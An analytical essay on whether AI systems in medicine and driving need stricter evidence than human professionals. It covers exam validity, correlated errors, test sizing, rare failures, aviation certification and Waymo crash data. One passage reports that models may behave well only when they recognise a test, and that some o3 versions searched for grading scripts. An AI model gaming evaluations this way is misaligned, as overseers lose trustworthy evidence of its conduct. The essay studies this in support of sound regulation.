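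A higher pass mark for the models would hardly have helped, because a perfect score on the first measure would have been only 5 points higher, while the score fell by about 60 points when people used the models. The participants were acting out invented cases, and people might describe their own symptoms more carefully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, nobody could have predicted the users' results from the models' scores alone.

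Getting the facts out of a patient is part of a doctor's job, and some medical exams test this skill with actors playing patients. A parity standard for AI health advice should therefore compare a patient using the system with a patient talking to a doctor. Comparing a doctor who has to question the patient with a model that receives a complete written summary would be a mistake.

### The same software in another hospital

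The Epic Sepsis Model did worse in new places than in its developer's own studies. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built it to warn hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis. One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the figure was 76–83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, covering 922,754 cases, and found a figure of 65%.

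The outside results behind that average ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures may have been accurate for its own sites, but they were a poor guide for hospitals elsewhere. One outside team, at the University of Michigan, reported in 2021 that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while setting off alerts for 18% of all patients.

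Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found success rates of 82–92%. This was a big improvement, but results still varied greatly between institutions, and the model raised many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

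An alert can be more useful in one hospital than in another even if the software works equally well in both. A model might catch 80% of sepsis cases and raise a false alarm for 20% of other patients. In a hospital where 50 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it would give 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so about one in six would be correct. Where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it would give 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so about one in 13 would be correct. Nurses in the second hospital would have more reason to ignore its alerts.

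Doctors' results depend on the workplace too, as the study of Pennsylvania hospitals found. But a doctor who moves to a new hospital can notice that the patients are different and ask colleagues what to watch for, whereas an alert with a fixed threshold will keep using it until somebody changes it.

### A difference of degree

People and AI systems can both behave better when they know they are being tested, so a test is better evidence of ability than of conduct. A model that lacks knowledge of pharmacology won't gain it by recognising a test. Recognising the test can help it find the answers, since some versions of o3 looked for the grading script in up to a third of runs on certain tests, but testers can block access to the script. Conduct is harder to assess, because a system that recognises a test may follow instructions, admit mistakes and avoid shortcuts only during the test.

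Behaving differently when tested is a worse problem in AI systems than in people, but so far only in degree. People get tired of acting a part, and colleagues notice. A model can keep it up for as long as it can spot the test, and every copy will do the same. But testers can give a model the same request with and without signs of a test, and can sometimes read its reasoning or change what it has learned about its graders, none of which they can do with a medical student.

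If models could recognise nearly every test, their results would be almost no evidence of how they behave in real use, and the difference between them and human professionals in this respect would become one of kind. In measurements so far, models have not recognised tests that reliably, although newer models have generally been better at telling tests from real use.

A higher pass mark offers little protection, since a system that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test can reach any mark. Adding more recognisable cases doesn't help either, because a million of them reveal no more than a thousand about how the system behaves when it isn't being watched. A regulator can get better evidence from wider coverage, by testing with real requests and untrained users, repeating the test in each new type of hospital, and sampling decisions after approval without any signal that the system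 could detect. Researchers sometimes check doctors in a similar way, by sending actors who pose as ordinary patients, though Utah does not require this for a licence.

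## How copying, volume and speed change the evidence needed

An AI system should be compared with all the people who would otherwise do its work. Supporters of stricter standards would demand more of AI because a system that misunderstands a drug interaction endangers everyone who uses it, while a doctor with the same misunderstanding endangers only their own patients. But without the system, its users would face the mistakes of thousands of doctors instead.

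### The same average, a wider spread

As an illustration, suppose patients need a million prescribing decisions a month, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. We should expect 10,000 errors a month, whether one AI system makes all the decisions or 1,000 doctors share them. What can differ is how far the total strays from 10,000. If n is the number of decisions, p the chance of an error in each, and ρ the correlation between errors in any two decisions, the variance of the total is

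np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the total will nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950.

Over a million decisions, a correlation of just 0.01 between errors makes the total number of errors about as uncertain as if a system were equally likely to have an error rate of zero or 2%. Such a system would make either no errors or about 20,000, with an average of 10,000.

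This spread comes from not knowing how common a flaw's effects will be, or from something that affects many patients at once, such as a faulty update or a sudden rise in the use of a drug the system mishandles. A flaw in every copy does not produce it by itself. If a system always mishandles one drug, and each patient independently has a 1% chance of taking it, the total will be close to 10,000 every month.

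Doctors' errors are correlated too, because a careless doctor is careless with many patients. Suppose each of the 1,000 doctors makes 1,000 decisions, with a correlation of 0.01 between errors by the same doctor and none between errors by different doctors. The standard deviation is then about 330. If errors by different doctors also had a correlation of 0.001, perhaps because the doctors learned from the same textbook, the standard deviation would rise to about 3,200. So the spread for doctors can be a thirtieth or a third of the AI system's, depending on a correlation that would be very hard to detect.

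Each patient faces a 1% risk in all these examples, so copying alone justifies a higher pass mark for AI only if errors do more harm when they happen together. For example, 20,000 errors in one month and none in the next would have to do more harm than 10,000 in each month.

### When the spread does harm

Copying, volume and speed sometimes change the evidence needed. Suppose hospitals can treat 15,000 victims of prescribing errors a month. They can treat everyone if there are 10,000 victims every month, but if the number is equally likely to be zero or 20,000, an average of 2,500 victims a month will go untreated. A regulator could respond by requiring fewer errors, limiting how many patients use the same system, or ensuring hospitals have spare capacity.

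Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two advisers each make errors in 1% of cases, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two advisers are each wrong 1 time in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong about 1 time in 200, so the second adviser catches only about half of the first one's mistakes. A patient who checks one chatbot's bad answer with another may feel reassured without being much safer.

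A third concern is that the same people may lose out everywhere if many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A job applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually try another, but this doesn't help if every employer uses the same software. *Picking on the Same Person*, published in 2022, examined whether algorithmic monoculture leads to the same outcomes for the same people.

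In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms picked one of 20 language models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Random selection isn't the ideal, though, because firms that judged applicants perfectly for the same job would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The exclusion rate is therefore worrying only to the extent that the models are wrong about the people they exclude.

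Monoculture can also lower the overall quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple job market in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithmic ranking that is available to both. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it might find someone the algorithm had underrated. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

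This result is surprising because it requires no sudden shock and no flaw that makes the algorithm worse than people. However, it shows only that such a level of accuracy exists. An algorithm that ranked everyone correctly would give the firms the two best candidates. The result also depends on firms competing for the same people, whereas one patient's correct prescription does not stop another patient from getting one.

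Later work suggests that the loss may be limited even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Kim and colleagues ran another simulation in which each firm could hire only one person. A single shared model gave the firms the worst results of the language-model options, but the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

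### How often models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them helps. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people too.

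*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Copies of one model are even less useful as second opinions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 estimation questions. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those from different models 0.59. By the formula for independent judges that Kohli used for a panel of nine, 30 answers from one model are worth

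30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.91) = 1.1

independent answers. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, it would have fallen by at least 74%. Letting the copies debate made their answers more alike but hardly more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small open models with extended reasoning turned off, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current systems. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also reports high correlations between a model's repeated answers, from 0.53 to 0.97.

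These correlations are between several answers to the same question, so they are relevant to a second opinion. They don't apply to the earlier formula for a million different patients, where ρ would usually be far smaller. A model that always gets one question wrong will make perfectly correlated errors on it, but most patients will never ask that question.

The evidence on forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about whether particular events would happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast probability. By this measure, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors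 even if they worked independently. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from the same measure and similar questions.

### People share mistakes too

The best comparison between people and AI comes from programming. Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write programs for the same task and using the answer most of the programs give. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing it with the others. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases.

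At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. Some students made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several mistakes that others also made.

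Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of their 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently. The ratio for the students' programs was about ten. However, the students all used the programming language Pascal, and the ratio for the 13 AI programs in Pascal was 155. The smaller overall ratio therefore doesn't show that AI agents make more varied mistakes than people do. Many of the agents' programs drew the wrong circle around three points, whichever language they were written in.

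Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of the expected amount.

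Doctors' errors partly cancel out when their diagnoses are combined. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used written cases that doctors and medical students had solved independently. An individual included the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5% of the time, and combining nine people's lists raised this to 85.6%. That is a far bigger improvement than Fortuna and Bertalanič got from 30 copies of a model, though the tasks were very different. The combined list still missed the diagnosis in about one case in seven, so some cases mislead many doctors in the same way.

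A human second opinion can be particularly useful to someone relying on AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five models, all now old, on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five, an individual doctor included it 30–38% of the time, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. If newer models still miss diagnoses that doctors catch this often, a regulator concerned about shared errors would do better to keep some human review than to require a second model.

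### How much testing one model deserves

Copying also affects the consequences of a mistake in the test itself. On the imaginary exam with a standard error of 6.3 points, a board will misjudge many individual doctors by several points. But its estimate of the average level of 10,000 doctors will have a standard error of only 0.063 points, because the scores that are too high offset those that are too low. If an AI system does all the work instead, and takes the exam once, there is nothing to offset a lucky score. (A fault in the exam, such as a missing topic, can bias everyone's score in the same direction, however many doctors take it.)

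We can work out how much testing is worthwhile by adding the cost of misjudging a candidate to the cost of the test:

NLσ² ÷ n + cn

N is the number of cases the candidate will handle and n the number of test items. L is the loss per case from misjudging the candidate's quality, σ² the variance of a single test item, and c the cost of an item. The formula assumes that the loss grows with the square of the misjudgment. Adding items makes the first term smaller and the second larger, and the total is lowest when

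n* = σ√(NL ÷ c)

Suppose σ is 1, L is $40 and c is $10. A doctor who will handle 10,000 cases then warrants a test with 200 items. An AI system that will handle 100 million cases, the combined caseload of 10,000 such doctors, warrants a test with 20,000 items.

| | One doctor | 10,000 doctors | One AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Test items in total | 200 | 2 million | 20,000 |
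| Cost of testing | $2,000 | $20 million | $200,000 |

The AI system should face 100 times as much testing as any one doctor, but that is only a hundredth of the testing the board gives all the doctors combined. Someone who wants stricter standards could correctly cite the first comparison, and a developer could correctly cite the second. If the system took the doctors' 200-item test, the expected loss from misjudging it would equal the total for the 10,000 doctors. It should be tested more because a single longer test reduces the expected loss across all 100 million cases. Scale therefore justifies stronger evidence about AI, even when the pass mark is the same.

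Statisticians have found a similar rule for clinical trials. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) weighs the benefit of choosing a better treatment for future patients against the harm of giving some trial patients a worse one. For large populations, the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of people who might need the treatment. In one example, with 100 patients in all and a standard treatment that works half the time, the best trial of a new treatment has nine patients. The square-root approximation gives 10, and it would give 100 for a population of 10,000.

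For very small populations, testing may not be worth its cost. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives an example in which a trial has a fixed cost of $1 million. For fewer than 3,000 patients, the best choice is to approve the treatment on existing evidence without a trial. The example assumes that the treatment is probably worthwhile. A regulator who does not already believe this about a specialised AI tool should not approve it just because few people will use it.

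The formula accounts only for random error, so a regulator with $200,000 should still spend some of it on independent markers and a wider range of cases.

### Failures too rare to see in a trial

A trial with no failures does not prove that failures never happen. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial, we set this chance to 5%:

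(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n cases produce no failures, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n, which gives the earlier figure of 3,000 clean cases to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n with one failure and about 6.3 ÷ n with two.

The missile programs, for example, each had to pass 200 random tests without a failure before the main experiment. By the rule of three, a program that passed could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%. In the main experiment, the worst AI program failed 10,469 of a million tests, or about 1%, and the worst student program did almost as badly. A program that fails 1% of the time will pass 200 tests about one time in eight, so it is not surprising that a bad one got through among dozens of candidates. The initial tests could not distinguish the worst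 AI program from the 27 of 48 that never failed in a million tests.

Ordinary trials cannot demonstrate much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability required of software on which lives depend. Showing that failures happen less than once in a billion cases takes about three billion cases without a failure, or 95 years at one case per second. Having separately written programs vote does not solve this problem, because nobody can run enough tests to show that their very rare failures are independent.

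Ten thousand copies of an AI system could work through three billion cases in about three and a half days, but someone would still have to supply that many new, realistic cases and find out which answers were wrong.

High volume makes any uncertainty left after testing more serious. Suppose a doctor and an AI system have each handled 3,000 renewals without a serious error. Both could still have an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean two serious errors a year for a doctor with 2,000 renewals and 2,000 for a system with two million. To rule out more than ten a year, the system would need to handle 600,000 trial cases without a serious error. But that limit would raise the required standard as well as the amount of evidence. It allows one error in 200,000 renewals, so a doctor who met it would make one serious error every hundred years. A regulator should not demand this merely because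 the system is large, since 1,000 doctors sharing the same work could also make 2,000 serious errors a year.

### How quickly a flaw comes to light

A fast system can harm many people before anyone stops it. The number depends on whether the flaw is discovered after a certain time or after a certain number of failures. Suppose a doctor renews 200 prescriptions a month, an AI system renews a million, and both have a flaw that harms a patient in one of every 1,000 renewals. If the flaw is discovered after a month, the AI system will have harmed about 1,000 patients and the doctor probably none. If it is discovered after five patients have been harmed, the total is five in both cases, though the AI system will reach it much sooner.

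| How people discover the flaw | Patients harmed by the doctor | Patients harmed by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| An audit after three months | 0.6 | 3,000 |
| Ten patients with visible harm | 10 | 10 |
| Ten patients with visible harm, then one day to stop | 10 | 43 |
| Ten patients with symptoms, which take six months to appear | 11 | 6,010 |

If an audit finds the flaw after three months, the system has harmed 5,000 times as many patients as the doctor. If the flaw is instead found after ten visible failures, both have harmed about the same number, because the system reaches ten failures in about seven hours and the doctor in just over four years. If switching the system off takes another day, it harms more patients than the doctor, but the ratio is still far below 5,000 to one.

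The last row is the most dangerous case, because if the harm takes six months to appear, the system will have harmed about 6,000 people before the first of them has symptoms. Even the most careful monitoring can't prevent this. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before release when failures are slow to appear, like kidney damage, or hard to recognise. It can rely more on monitoring when failures are obvious, like a wrong dose that a pharmacist would notice at the counter.

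Visible failures are useful only if somebody counts them together. If ten patients in ten towns have the same reaction, each local doctor may put it down to bad luck. With a central reporting system, a regulator could recognise the pattern within hours. Incomplete reporting delays this. If people report only one failure in 50, it will take 15 days to get ten reports about the AI system, which will have harmed about 500 patients by then. Ten reports about the doctor would take more than 200 years, so nobody would find that doctor's flaw this way.

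Thousands of doctors with different flaws could do as much harm as one flawed AI system, and finding all their flaws would take thousands of investigations. High volume makes an undetected flaw more harmful, but it also produces the evidence needed to detect the flaw.

### Repairs and updates

Once engineers understand a flaw in an AI system, they can correct it in every copy. A medical board that discovers a common misunderstanding among doctors has to write to all of them, and some may not read the letter or change their habits. Repairing an AI system can therefore prevent far more harm than retraining one doctor, and one good test can reveal a flaw that every copy shares.

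But any change to a model can also introduce new errors, and a test of the old version may not apply to the new one. In the earlier illustration, an AI system that will handle 100 million cases should be tested on 20,000 items. If the developer replaces it at regular intervals, so that 25 versions handle four million cases each, the best test for each version has only 4,000 items. The 25 tests still require 100,000 items in total, five times as many as for a system that never changes. Stallard and colleagues address a similar problem in clinical trials, where a better treatment may arrive at any time. They base the size of the trial on the number of patients expected before that happens.

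These figures rest on the assumption that evidence about one version is no help in assessing the next, which is usually too pessimistic. Suppose doctors have checked 3,000 decisions by the old version and found no serious errors, so its serious error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The developer can then run both versions on 30,000 new requests and ask doctors to check only the decisions that differ. If the versions disagree on 1% of requests, the doctors read 300 cases instead of 30,000. If none of the differences introduces a serious error, the update has probably added fewer than 1 serious error per 10,000 requests. The new version's rate is then probably below 1.1 in 1,000, although the confidence that both limits hold could be as low as 90%.

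Comparing two versions this way works best when the output is a clear decision, such as whether to renew a prescription. Two versions of a health chatbot will rarely give identical answers, so doctors would have to read many more answers. The comparison also covers only the kinds of request in the sample, and an update might change how the system handles other kinds.

A developer can limit the remaining risk by releasing an update to a few patients first. If an update harms one patient in 1,000 and the developer takes a week to notice, an immediate release to everyone in the million-renewals example would harm about 230 people. A release to 1% of patients would harm two or three. But if the update repairs a flaw that is already harming one patient in 1,000, keeping the other 99% on the old version for that week would also harm about 230 people. Gradual release makes sense for new features,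 but for an urgent repair it can be more dangerous than immediate release.

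## What the law asks of drivers, pilots, vehicles, aircraft and AI developers

Like AI developers, aircraft makers produce many copies of one design, and a design flaw endangers everyone who flies in any of the copies. Aviation law has long set a far stricter assessment standard for aircraft than for pilots. Regulators have a precedent for testing an AI system much as we test people if they see it as a kind of pilot, and for far stricter testing if they see it as a kind of aircraft. Self-driving cars are harder to classify because each one is both a vehicle and a driver.

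### Pilots and aircraft

American airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, though some military pilots and aviation graduates qualify with fewer. They must also hold a medical certificate and pass a written exam and a flight test. In the flight test, an examiner may ask for a steep turn and check that the candidate stays within 100 feet of the starting altitude. Airlines keep retraining and rechecking their pilots, usually in simulators. But no rule limits a pilot's rate of fatal mistakes, and nobody could measure that rate for one person.

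For aircraft systems, regulators do set maximum rates, which depend on how much harm a failure could do.

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

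The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed system failures to cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the allowance equally among them.

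By the rule of three, a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years without a failure to show such a low rate. Makers therefore have to argue that a design complies. Their engineers work out what would happen if each function failed, which combinations of faults could cause that failure, and how likely those combinations are.

Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one in 1,000 of the first computer's failures also disables the second, perhaps because of a leak in the bay that houses them, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the limit allows. Under a separate rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

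Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for software in this way, so regulators look at how its makers wrote and checked it. The usual standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For example, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must exercise every decision in it. A neural network that recognises runways has no line of code for any particular marking, so its maker can't comply in the usual way.

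These arguments can fail if their assumptions are wrong. When Boeing assessed a control system for the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, so it rated the failure as major instead of catastrophic. The system later pushed down the noses of two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The aircraft has to meet a higher pass mark than the pilot, with stronger evidence. The range of situations that each assessment covers is harder to compare. Aircraft certification covers the failures that engineers have anticipated, and the pilot is there partly to handle the rest. An AI system that replaced the pilot would remove that protection, so its maker would also have to show how well it handles situations that engineers had not anticipated.

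### A driving test and a self-driving car

British learner drivers take a theory test and then drive with an examiner for about 40 minutes. They can make up to 15 minor mistakes and still pass, but they fail if they make a single serious one. British roads have roughly one death per 200 million vehicle miles, so a drive of perhaps 15 miles provides almost no direct evidence about a candidate's risk of killing someone. As in a medical exam, the examiner infers that risk largely from what we know about people.

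Once on the road, new drivers have to meet the same standard as everyone else. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on a driving lesson to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. The legal benchmark for safe driving is still a "careful and competent" driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

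The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same benchmark to self-driving cars. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the same level of safety as those drivers.

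This standard requires parity with good drivers rather than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 10% of the miles and have 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then have 60% of the crashes in 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is a third below the average. A car with a crash rate only 20% below the average would not meet the standard.

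The government's legal advisers had also considered requiring the cars to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Some respondents to earlier consultations wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that adopting one could delay the cars and their benefits. It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation that uses the "careful and competent" benchmark.

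Britain's ten draft principles for automated vehicles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with the emergency services. They contain no numerical target, because British trials will be too small for some time to show whether a car has met one, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to let the car on the road. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone who drives well enough to start training as an examiner.

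The department reasons that vehicles that show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers overall. That inference is much better supported for people than for software, but a test of behaviour can still rule out bad systems with little effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. But a system with all 14 competencies could still have a rare and deadly flaw, so the Act also requires the government to monitor self-driving cars and report on their safety every year.

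The principles were still a draft in late November 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and MPs debated the rules on 25 November. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the draft sets no competence requirement for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the cars. Asking for the rules to cover technicians is sensible, because a badly aligned sensor could make a safe design dangerous. The government expects the full rules to be in place in the second half of 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

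Since May 2026, regulations have allowed companies to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services. The first permits are short, later ones can be longer, and the government can suspend or withdraw them on safety grounds (University of Warwick, *Expert comment automated vehicles permits for automated passenger services regulations 2026*). Human drivers have no such trial period before getting a full licence, although British drivers lose their licence if they get six penalty points within two years of passing their test.

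### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The last column of the table uses a faster rate of 4 million miles a week. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had passed that rate by March 2026, according to EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes*.

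| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | 53 years |

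Waymo's cars have probably now driven the distance in the first row, but the result in that row holds only if no one has died in any crash involving them, whoever caused it. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo could leave out crashes that other drivers caused, but it would then need to compare its record with a human death rate that leaves them out too. At the national rate, only two or three deaths would be expected in 220 million miles of human driving, which is too few for a useful comparison.

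Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. In the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with rates from police-reported human crashes, matched for location and for type of road and vehicle. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with reported injuries (confidence interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76–98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo. Across all types, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to the Department for Transport.

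Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The analysis used data from Waymo, but claims depend less than crash reports on how a company describes an accident.

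In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. From descriptions of Waymo's crashes, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of them to the police, or might have. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 60% to 76% for that reduction.

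Collision Repair Mag reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. The Austin result means very little, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, and at the overall human rate we should expect about two crashes over that distance. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is a better reason for caution about new cities. The study also left out freeways, because Waymo didn't use them without a driver at the time.

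The companies write the crash descriptions, which may leave out important facts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge similar descriptions by a similar rule. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police force elsewhere in its report, but the model classed 237 of them as not worth reporting because the description never mentioned the police. If the IIHS researchers missed as many of Waymo's reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

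Another weakness of injury figures is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars therefore make Waymo's advantage in injuries look larger than it would be if every car carried passengers, but they can't explain the lower number of crashes.

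Waymo's cars therefore very probably crash less often than the average human driver in the places where they have driven most. This does not establish that they crash less often than a careful and competent British driver. Under the draft British principles, any comparison should use sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that American results would carry over to London's complex roads. The committee also heard about cars that hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres and interacted badly with the emergency services. A car that blocks an ambulance may never appear in the crash statistics, so assessments should cover more than crashes.

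### How safe people want the cars to be

Most drivers think they drive better than average, so a promise that a car is safer than the average driver may not impress them. In three experiments with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high, perhaps unrealistically high, safety standards (*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2021). They attributed this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's high opinion of their own driving, and found both hard to overcome.

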